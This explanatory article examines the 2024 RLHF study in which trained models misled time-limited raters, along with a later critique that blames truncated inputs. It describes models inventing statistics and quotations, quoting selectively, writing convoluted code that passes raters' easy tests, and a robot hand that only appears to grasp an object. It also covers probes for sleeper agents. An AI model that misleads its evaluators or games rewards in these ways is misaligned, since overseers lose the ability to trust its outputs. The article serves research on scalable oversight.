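# Would expert evaluators be misled as rushed raters were? What the evidence on human feedback shows

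## What the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text. The method exists because it is hard to write a formula for a good answer, such as a helpful summary, but almost anyone can read two summaries and pick the better one.

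The raters, or evaluators, who judge a model's answers can be wrong. When they cannot tell an answer that is right from one that only looks right, a model trained on their ratings receives the same reward for both, and training may favour answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using raters who had three to ten minutes per judgment. The disagreement since then is about how widely the result applies, particularly whether it would hold for specialists who took as long as they needed.

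### From ratings to training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) formally describes RLHF in three steps. First, people rate a sample of the model's outputs. Each rating can be written as *y = f(H, x, ε)*, where *x* is the output, *H* is the person judging it and *ε* is random noise, such as a slip of attention. Second, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those ratings. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers often repeat the steps several times.

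In the third step, a reward model replaces the human raters, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The reward model reproduces any weaknesses in their ratings. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the result "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and added that a model soon learns to game it (quoted in Willison 2024). The dispute, however, concerns the more serious problem of wrong outputs that people accept. Text that scores well with a reward model but reads as rubbish to any person does limited harm, since people will reject it.

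Three measures are needed to tell whether that has happened. The gold label is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score raters. Human approval is the share of outputs that raters judge correct, whether or not they are. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. An invented example with 100 answers shows why approval alone is not enough:

| | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
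|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (by gold label) | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 54 | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Human approval | 66% | 78% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Approval rises by 12 points in both cases, but the model improves only in case B. In case A it gets as many answers wrong as before, and raters accept twice as many of them. A developer who looked only at approval would report the same success in both cases. Wen and colleagues call the pattern in case A "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because nobody set out to build a misleading model. They compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions the model fails cannot affect the rate.

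As Wen and colleagues note, the gold label typically comes from experts without a time limit, often several of them together, which makes it too expensive for training at scale. Studies of this kind therefore tend to assume that unhurried experts get the answer right.

### Two positions

Skeptics attribute raters' mistakes to the conditions they work under. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, much public feedback on chatbots comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison. Skeptics argue that when such people approve a wrong answer, it doesn't reveal a general limit of human judgment. They point out that the errors can be found, since otherwise there would be no gold labels to score the raters against. In their view, the effect should go away if the raters know the subject and are paid to take their time.

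Few writers defend that whole position, but some defend parts of it. Casper and colleagues class mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care as "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them, though not remove them entirely. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research goes further in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). Scalable oversight is the problem of judging an AI's actions even when the AI is very capable. Shlegeris argues that the more central case is an AI that takes too many actions for people to study each one long enough to understand it, rather than the commonly imagined case of actions too subtle for any human to grasp. For early systems not much smarter than people, he finds it implausible that a developer who spent the whole project's budget checking a dangerous action would fail to spot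 the danger. He also raises the possibility that larger models will learn from fewer examples, in which case the best strategy may be to buy "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers buy now.

Shlegeris only partly supports the skeptics, though. He holds that time is the bottleneck, but he does not conclude that developers will pay for enough of it. In the same post, he finds it very plausible that some actions will be too subtle to judge properly on the budget a developer would really spend on each one.

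Researchers disagree even about how rushed the raters are. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a model to search the web and answer questions at length. The contractors who compared its answers usually had at least an undergraduate degree, worked from a 17-page manual and took about ten minutes per comparison. In online arguments about the project, some alignment researchers took it as evidence that serious RLHF work puts most of its effort into getting people to reward the right thing. Others answered that a contractor hired through an agency, with a manual and a few minutes per item, is still a generalist thinking briefly. Both descriptions fit the facts, and neither shows how a specialist would have done.

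The opposing position is that human errors have a pattern, and that a model under training will learn it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster: "Human raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." The argument is that a reward model is trained to predict what raters will say, so if raters reliably approve a certain kind of mistake, a more accurate reward model will give that mistake a high score. More data does not help, because the data contain the error. A language model that then maximises the score is drawn towards the cases in which raters are wrong.

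This argument does not depend on the raters being lay people. The forum post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* claims that Yudkowsky's point holds even for raters recruited from a better-regarded pool at $50 an hour, but it offers no measurement in support. It also quotes a writer named Steiner, who says RLHF does "whatever it has learned makes you hit the “approve” button". Wen and colleagues extend the worry to developers, who normally catch a bad model by spot-checking a few outputs, because the outputs that mislead raters may mislead developers too.

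The camps disagree about which term in the formula for a rating contains most of the mistakes. If most are in the noise *ε*, adding raters will average them out. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of approving a given wrong answer, independently of the others. A majority of three approves it about 22% of the time, and a majority of nine about 10%. But if the mistake is in *f*, because all the raters hold the same misconception, nine raters will approve the answer as readily as one. Such a mistake is a blind spot, a kind of error that an evaluator misses systematically rather than by chance.

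Skeptics can accept all of this and keep their position, because a systematic error need not be permanent. A blind spot that comes from not knowing biochemistry disappears when a biochemist does the rating. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when a system perfectly maximises human ratings. It includes no estimate of how many blind spots a given expert has, or of how much training it takes to reach them, and an argument from principle cannot settle either question. But skeptics have to explain why the errors would run out. Casper and colleagues, who call hurry a tractable problem, also list a "fundamental" one: "Even given perfect information and extended time, humans can still provide poor feedback" when the examples are hard to evaluate.

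Both camps agree that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Even Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who blame the experiment's result largely on bugs in its training setup, write in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they are "not questioning the general claim". Their objection is a separate one about whether the experiment measured what it was meant to measure, and one can accept or reject it without taking a view on whether experts would be misled.

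### What separates an expert from a lay rater

Replacing crowdworkers with experts usually changes four things at once: the evaluators' knowledge, their time, their access to evidence and tools, and their incentives. A study that changes all four together cannot show which one mattered.

The word "expert" properly refers to knowledge, meaning professional or research-level command of the subject. An expert can notice that a drug dose is off by a factor of ten, or that a proof uses a theorem outside its conditions, even when nothing in the answer gives the mistake away. This knowledge is separate from how much time a rater has. A chemist with ninety seconds is still an expert evaluator, but may do worse than a patient amateur with an afternoon and a textbook. In other cases the extra time doesn't help, because a layman won't see a flaw he has no concept for, however often he rereads the answer.

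Access to evidence and tools covers what the rater can see and run. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object while raters watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A professor of robotics watching the same renderings would have lacked the same information, although she might have asked for a second camera sooner. The forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You* treats this as a general mechanism, in which evaluators who see only part of what happened give more positive feedback than the facts warrant. Developers can also improve the evidence without changing the rater. Nakano and colleagues had their model collect references while it browsed, so that people could check its facts more easily. Similarly, letting raters run code gives them more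 evidence about whether it works.

The differences interact. Casper and colleagues point out that a rater who has all the information but no time to read it in effect has only partial information.

Incentives are easy to overlook because a rater's CV does not show them. Many raters earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards cutting corners, and some knowledge workers now give the task to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of asking a human. A senior specialist paid by the hour has less reason to hurry, but may also have less reason to care about each item after rating hundreds in a week. Studies that pay a bonus for correct judgments change raters' incentives without adding to their knowledge, so their raters are not typical of lay raters in ordinary work.

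### Experts as outside judges and experts as trainers

People in this debate often conflate two questions. The first is whether experts are misled by the outputs of a model trained to please lay raters. The second is whether they are misled when the model was trained to please experts.

Suppose that out of every 100 kinds of wrong answer a model could give, lay raters catch 70, and experts catch those 70 plus 25 of the other 30. If developers train the model against lay raters until its only wrong answers are of the 30 kinds they miss, experts will still catch about five in six, assuming all kinds are equally common. This is what the skeptics expected, since the answers that fool lay raters mostly don't fool experts. But if developers train the model against experts to the same point, its remaining wrong answers will be of the five kinds experts miss. The experts will catch none of them,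 though they know as much as before. The results differ because only the second model was rewarded for getting wrong answers past experts.

Real training does not sort errors so cleanly, and the example leaves out the skeptics' best reply. If experts approve only five kinds of wrong answer, giving the right answer may be the easier way to win their approval. The model might then make so few mistakes that it hardly matters how many of them the experts miss. A high false positive rate on a handful of errors can be better than a low one on thousands. Training under expert raters could lead to this outcome or to a smaller set of errors that nobody notices, depending on how hard the task is for the model and how strongly training optimizes for approval. A study in which experts only inspect a finished model cannot show which outcome to expect.

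The inference is safer in the other direction. If experts already accept many wrong answers from a model trained only to please lay people, the two groups share blind spots, and having experts do the rating gives no reason to expect those blind spots to disappear. So a "no" to the first question also counts against the experts on the second, while a "yes" leaves the second open.

The line between the two situations is also easy to cross. A company may train on lay ratings and ask experts to audit the model before release. The experts are outside judges as long as the audit stays separate from training. Once the company trains on their complaints, or tries ten versions and keeps the one the experts like best, their judgment becomes a target too, though a weaker one than in full RLHF. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a company has. According to a Guardian report excerpted in Casilli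 (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the contractor GlobalLogic divides the people who rate Google's AI into "generalist raters" and "super raters". Google said in the same report that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Another reason the second question is harder to study is the gold label. To find out whether experts overlook errors in a model trained on expert ratings, a researcher needs a way of knowing the truth that does not share the experts' blind spots, which rules out another panel of similar experts. The researcher has to use tasks whose answers can be checked without expert judgment, such as by running exhaustive tests on a program, or plant errors in advance, or investigate for much longer than any rater was given.

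## The 2024 experiment and the people who rated its outputs

Before 2024, researchers already had many examples of AI systems gaming a score. Some of these misled nobody, such as a program that collected points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. In others, the model could mislead people, but only because researchers had told it to or had trained it on misleading behaviour. Wen and colleagues, a group from Tsinghua University, Anthropic and three American universities, wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would produce a misleading model when nobody had asked for one. They released their results in September 2024 and published them in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

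Paid raters judged answers that one model gave before and after RLHF. They did not know which version had written an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 English words. Each original question has four options. Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

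The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems like those in programming contests. The model's Python solution counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each test is a sample input with its correct output, and problems have 34 tests on average.

Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and they are far weaker than the systems people use now. Meta's Llama-2-7B did the reading task, and Deepseek-Coder-7B did the programming. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, using 531 answers with arguments for reading and 2,148 reference programs for code. They then applied proximal policy optimization, a standard RLHF algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps towards outputs with higher scores.

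The scores came from three different sources, two for reading and one for programming:

- The task-specific reward for reading was a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The verdicts came from an earlier study of AI debate, which had told its judges to do their best without a time limit.
- The general reward for reading was a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better reply.
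- The programming reward was a simple rule. No large set of human verdicts on programs existed, so the researchers first watched how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the ones that the starting model's own attempts passed most often.

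The programming rule imitated the raters fairly well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.63 between two raters. Full correctness predicted the raters' verdicts less well than the rule did, with a correlation of 0.49.

The researchers did not use any of the raters' verdicts reported in the paper for training. On the reading task, the raters judged a model that had been trained to please other people. The programming task came closer to training a model to please its own raters, because the researchers had designed the reward to mimic how those raters checked code.

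### Who the raters were

The phrase "non-expert crowdworkers" fits some of these people better than others. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired raters through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The researchers began with 45 raters, gave each ten practice arguments to judge, and kept 35 after removing those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed with whatever the model had argued.

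Ten college students in computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. All had experience with Python, and some had done competitive programming. The researchers started with 20 people and narrowed the group to ten after a practice round of ten programs. They dropped people who cheated, for example by submitting evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work, and people who were too careless, such as those who gave a program input in the wrong format and then marked the program wrong.

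The reading raters were crowdworkers in the sense that they were hired online and paid per item for short tasks. The term is misleading if it suggests anonymous, unvetted people, because screening removed the most gullible before the experiment started. It doesn't fit the programming students, who knew the subject they were judging, though not as well as a senior engineer would.

The label "non-expert" is harder to apply. The paper at one point calls its raters "expert human subjects", which overstates their expertise. But it isn't obvious what expert knowledge would be on the reading task. The questions were about a passage on the screen, and raters such as teachers and editors read closely for a living. They were short of time, though, with only three minutes for each question. The programmers had ten minutes for each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

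The pay gave both groups a reason to try. A reading verdict earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, which works out at $60 an hour for a perfect rater using the full three minutes and $30 for one who was always wrong. Programming raters earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on how confident they said they were:

| Programming verdict | Pay |
|---|---|
| Right, with 100% confidence | $9 |
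| Right, with 75% confidence | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, with 75% confidence | $2 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | $1 |

This scheme rewarded raters for overstating their confidence. A rater who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence labels as real probabilities. The main results depend only on whether the rater put the chance that an output was correct above 50%. If so, the output counted as approved; otherwise, including when the rater was "unsure", it counted as rejected.

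### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. The error rate in the table below is the share of all verdicts, on both correct and incorrect outputs, that disagreed with the gold label.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
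| Error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the rise | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness on the reading task fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* puts the levels at about 52% before training and 50% after. That is no better than guessing on a question with two options, so the raters were judging arguments from a model that did not know the answers.

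The changes in approval, error and correctness together show where the extra approval came from. Let *w* be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved. Then the change in *w* is

*Δw = (Δapproval + Δerror − Δcorrectness) / 2*

because each additional wrong answer that raters accept adds to both approval and error, while changes in how they treat correct answers cancel out. For the general reward this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points in total, so practically the whole gain came from wrong answers. The programming figures give nearly the same picture if correctness stayed level. The task-specific reward did worse. If correctness again stayed level, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved correct answers fell by about 5. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing and the right ones slightly less so, which a simple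 story about better writing would not predict.

The false positive rates come from a smaller sample than the other figures. The researchers drew 250 questions for each comparison. In 200 of them, the two versions were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and in the other 50 only one version was right. The researchers reweighted all the results except the false positive rates to match how often each case occurs. The false positive rates use only the questions where both versions were wrong, roughly a hundred at most, so each has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Rises of 18 to 24 points are too large for chance alone to explain, but their exact size is uncertain.

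Wen and colleagues checked whether a few unusually gullible raters had produced the effect. They compared each rater's error rates on the starting and trained models, and found that most raters made errors more often on the trained model. The p-values in the table give the probability of an average change at least this large if training had made no difference. In the programming task, nine of the ten raters did worse on the trained model, but the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with so few raters.

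The researchers also checked whether the raters had put in less effort. Raters on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. So the raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs even though they worked at least as hard.

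As a last check, the researchers trained further models on the gold labels themselves, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than the training algorithm. The programming result is more convincing, because on the reading task the new reward tracked the truth but also stopped rewarding good arguments. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many raters marked themselves unsure. That version may have misled fewer people only because it wasn't trained to argue well.

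### How wrong answers got past the raters

The raters' written reasons for their verdicts show what persuaded them. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds. The starting model gave a loose argument about costs and subscriptions. The trained model produced what looked like quotations, with named researchers, a 2006 study and a benefit to the British economy of $1.7 billion a year. The rater accepted the trained model's answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

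Other quotations were real but selective. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The starting model and the trained model both wrongly chose the alien race and quoted lines from the story in support. A rater found the starting model's quotation irrelevant but thought the trained model's quotation settled the question. Raters can catch an invented quotation by looking it up, but this helps much less with a genuine quotation taken out of context, because they need to know what the rest of the story contains.

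Some of the improvement came from making fewer obvious mistakes. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, and raters caught the contradiction at once. The trained model more often stuck to one option throughout. It also produced arguments in which each step seemed to follow from the last, although one did not. In a question about hybrid journals, which publish some articles openly and keep others behind a paywall, it reasoned from how authors pay to the wrong conclusion about which kind of open access the journals use. The rater thought the logic was reasonable.

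The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branches and nested loops. They also avoided the mistakes raters looked for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when tickets cost 25 roubles and people pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100. The starting model's program looked at the notes held by the previous two customers without checking that there were two previous customers. Raters spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it made that check and passed all five tests its rater wrote.

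In the most striking example, the task was to write a program that reads a list of numbers, then a series of pairs of positions in that list, and prints an answer for each pair. The starting model put the decision for each pair into a short function called "check", which made the program's mistake easy to find. The trained model used nested loops full of conditions and no helper functions. The rater couldn't follow the logic, so they wrote tests instead, and accepted the program when it passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

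Wen and colleagues give the same figure, 26.8%, for a second program, which passed four tests written by its rater and left the rater completely confident. In that example, the starting model's program passed none of the real tests. The repeated number may be a coincidence or an error in one of the captions, but it doesn't affect how the programs got past their raters.

The raters' four tests were far from representative of the real ones. If they had been picked at random from those, a program that passes 26.8% of the real tests would pass all four with a probability of 0.268⁴, about one in 190. The raters tested simple inputs, which are quick to write and whose answers are easy to work out. The training reward had also depended on the two easiest tests, so the model had learned to write programs that work on simple inputs. Such programs could pass the raters' tests even though those tests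 were not used in training.

This allows a milder description than that of Wen and colleagues, who say the model may learn to predict and "hack" human tests. A program that handles easy cases and fails on hard ones is partly right, and training rewarded exactly that. But the rater was still misled about whether the program worked. More time might not have helped if the rater had spent it writing more simple tests. To catch the fault, the rater would need a different kind of test, such as a very long list, and some idea of where such programs tend to break.

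The researchers also tried to catch the wrong programs without human judgment. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its output is bad. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A model that has become misleading by accident may not represent its bad output as wrong, so there may be no internal signal for a probe to detect.

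### How much haste explains

The skeptics' interpretation has considerable support on the reading task. Before RLHF started, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They had three minutes for a passage of 3,700 words, which takes around fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and nothing in the setup suggests that these people knew more about the passages than the raters did.

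However, haste alone cannot explain the change. Training changed the text the raters saw, but they had the same time limit as before and used at least as much of it.

The 58.5% error rate is also hard for the skeptics to explain. About half of the model's answers were correct, so raters whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth would be wrong about half the time, however many answers they approved. Rushing raters should push their error rate towards 50% and no further. A rate above 50% means that the arguments were steering raters away from the right answer.

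With 250 questions, the 58.5% error rate has a margin of error of at least six points either way, so the evidence that errors rose from 42.9% is stronger than the evidence that raters ended up worse than chance. The error rate also exceeded 50% in only one of the two reading setups. In the other, which used the general reward, it reached only 48.2%, which is what one would expect if training had merely removed the few clues that hurried readers had been using.

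The programming results fit the skeptics' account less well. Those raters knew Python, had ten minutes and could run the code, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, and training barely changed that. Someone who rejected every program unread would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time, less often than the raters were after training. But the raters used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, which suggests that many of them, too, ran out of time.

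Skeptics can make the more careful claim that the effect required haste, even if haste was not its only cause. On this view, the trained model's invented statistics worked only because raters had no time to look for them in the passage, and a patient reader would have caught the model's errors as easily after training as before. The experiment cannot rule this out. A test would have raters with different amounts of time, or different levels of skill, judge both versions of the model, and would measure how much the false positive rate rose within each group. If untimed raters accepted 10% of the wrong answers both before and after training, the skeptics would be right. If they accepted 10% before and 30% after, extra time would have made them better judges without protecting them from the effect of training.

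Wen and colleagues did not run that comparison, and they list this as a limitation. They describe their time limits as "decent yet not redundant" and suggest studying how the conclusions change with more or less capable raters. They also note that they covered only two kinds of task and asked raters only to judge outputs as correct or incorrect, although more detailed feedback might be harder to game.

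The gold labels also limit the experiment. Wen and colleagues treat the judgments of unhurried experts as correct, so their study cannot show that such experts are mistaken. This is less of a problem for the programming half, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of anyone's opinion, although people still had to write the tests.

Haste was probably not the only problem, because the training reward that led to the 58.5% error rate came from judges who had no time limit. Those judges had not seen the full passages. The reward model did not see them either, which critics regard as a fault in the experiment. Unhurried ratings therefore also produced a misleading model, although the raters it misled were hurried.

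No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with expert raters or longer time limits, though a limited search could have missed one. The re-run in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examined the training code and the correctness of the model's answers but did not repeat the human study.

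## The re-run that blamed the training setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll offer an explanation based on the training setup rather than the raters' haste or lack of knowledge. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and later published it in the ICLR 2026 track for blog posts. They argue that the training code withheld so much text that the reading model had almost no way of learning to give correct answers and could raise its score only by sounding right.

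Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They began by re-running the published code on the reading task with the general reward. At first the results were as expected, with the reward rising during training and the share of correct answers falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not noticed that the starting model they released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that was using the passages to answer would not do this, so Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code to see what the model had been given to read.

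### What the model and the reward model could read

During RLHF, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, or roughly the first 360 words, though the passages average 3,700 words. Some would have needed trimming anyway, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, but that limit is about eight and a half times the cutoff the code used.

To find out how much this mattered, the critics gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each full passage, its shortened version, the question and the two options, and asked whether the shortened version was enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o classified it as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which developers hold back from training. To check GPT-4o's reliability, the critics also had it answer the questions from the full passages. It got 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions right.

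That check shows that GPT-4o could read the passages, but not that it could judge whether a shortened version was enough to answer the question. The prompt also set a strict standard: the short version had to let a reader reach the answer "unambiguously", so an opening page that only made one option more likely would count as insufficient. The true share of hopeless questions may be somewhat lower, but it is very unlikely to be small, because nine-tenths of the average passage was missing.

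The reward models had even less information. In both reading setups, they received the question, the two options and the trained model's answer with its argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the passage, so it could never compare an argument with its source.

### Why only persuasion could pay

Suppose two stories share the same question and the same two options, but the right answer is A for one story and B for the other. The reward model would give a response arguing for A the same score in both cases, because the story is not among its inputs. The score is *r(q, c, g)*, where *q* is the question with its options, *c* is the chosen option and *g* is the argument, but correctness also depends on the story *s*.

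This alone would not stop the trained model from learning to answer correctly. If the model could work out the answer, true arguments might be easier for it to make convincing, and the reward would then indirectly favour the truth. But for most questions this model could not work out the answer either. If 88% of questions are unanswerable from the shortened text, a model that gets all the others right and guesses on the rest will score about 56% (12 + 44), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing on every question.

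The model could also have picked whichever option sounded more likely from the question alone. That was a poor guide here, because Wen and colleagues had kept the wrong option that tempted the most people.

Training tries out many responses and strengthens the features of those that score well. Choosing the right option made no reliable difference to the score, so training would have done little to strengthen it. The argument could still raise the score, through a confident tone, a consistent line of reasoning and apt-looking quotations. Inventing a quotation carried no penalty, since the reward model had no text to check it against. Even if honest quotation had scored higher, the model often could not have quoted the relevant lines, because it had never received them. Always choosing the same letter carried no penalty either.

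The model may have invented the statistics about open-access journals because it had to write an argument about a text it had mostly not seen, which is a different problem from misrepresenting evidence it had.

### What happened with the full text

The critics then gave both the trained model and the reward model the whole story. To handle the longer input, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Meta's newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the prompts. The new model reasoned before giving its answer, whereas the original had to answer first and then justify it. The new reward-model prompt closely followed the one in the earlier study of AI debate whose judgments Wen and colleagues had used.

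They ran this version and then an ablation, a run that undoes one change to see what it contributed. The ablation kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. In the table, "reward hacking" means what the critics mean by it, that the training reward goes up while correctness goes down.

| | Original setup | All changes | All changes except the full text |
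|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Text the model could read | Opening only | Whole story | Opening only |
| Text the reward model could read | None | Whole story | None |
| Correct answers after training | About 50% | 72% | Close to 50% |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No | No |

With all the changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, and the trained model stopped favouring one letter. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. A starting score of 36% is well below chance on a two-option question, probably because some responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The critics noticed many such responses early in training. If so, part of the rise from 36% came from the model learning to finish its responses, and the smaller rise from 49% is the safer measure of what it learned about the stories.

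The ablation doesn't fit the critics' summary. They write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the two kinds of missing text, but when they took the text away again, the hacking did not come back. The gap between 72% and roughly 50% shows that the full text allowed the model to learn correct answers. It does not show that missing text caused the hacking, because the newer model or the new prompts had already eliminated the hacking.

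Chandna, Fluri and Carroll acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the slightly newer model from that of the modest prompt changes. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, because an effect that disappears with a slightly newer model may not carry over to other models, and one that disappears with modest prompt changes may not survive in more realistic conditions.

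The prompts deserve more suspicion than the critics give them. They describe an automatic check that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. They instruct the reward model to discount any other quotation, and to give its highest scores only when both the answer and the argument are correct. If the check ran in the ablation too, an invented quotation would have lost its value even though the reward model did not have the story. The re-run would then have both restored a missing input and added a defence against invented quotations, the original model's main tactic. The critics also had to retune several training settings for the new model, including the penalty for drifting from the starting point, which affects how hard training pushes towards a high score.

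The definition of reward hacking also makes the ablation look more reassuring than it is. A model that starts near chance has little room to get worse, and the original fall was only about two points. According to the critics' note on their charts, the training reward rose in every condition, so in the ablation it rose while correctness stayed near 50%. In the original experiment, human approval had also risen without correctness improving. The critics did not hire raters for any of their runs, so it is unknown whether the ablation's arguments became more convincing to people.

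That gap matters for the successful run as well. The model was right 72% of the time, but the 28% of answers it got wrong might be easier or harder to catch than before. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward. Wrong answers that raters approved would have fallen from about 24% of all outputs (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702), even though raters would have been more likely to accept any given wrong answer. The re-run shows that training on this reward can make a model much more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are as easy to spot as before.

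### The two setups nobody re-ran

The critics re-ran only one of the three original setups, reading with the general reward. They had a small academic computing budget, and each run with the full text took about three days on eight specialised processors. They see no reason why the task-specific reward would not have the same problem, and the argument about missing inputs applies to it directly. But they did not test this prediction, and the task-specific reward produced the experiment's worst error rate.

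The explanation is weaker for programming. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which shortened about 35% of them in the critics' summary and roughly 30% in their more detailed account. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, though some of the problems' reference solutions were longer. The critics suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. They also suggest that a model missing part of a description might write more complicated code to cover cases it could not see.

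Both suggestions are plausible, but around two-thirds of the descriptions were not cut off. The programming reward also still depended on how the programs performed, because it came from running each one on real tests, though only easy ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll themselves say they would be "somewhat surprised" if cut-off text accounted for most of the programming effect. They did not test this, so the increase in the programming raters' errors still stands, with the weaknesses it already had.

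### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the LessWrong version of the critique but not in the conference version. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the trained model as a "model organism", a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They still call the result unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, but they grant that intention is a matter of degree.

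They reply that cutting off long inputs, as they did with the passages, is common in popular training software. They accept that the leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid it, but say many other companies don't. This defends having a limit better than it defends the limit they chose, since Llama 2 had room for most of a typical passage. Trimming an occasional long document loses some accuracy, but training a model on questions that are mostly unanswerable changes the task it is learning.

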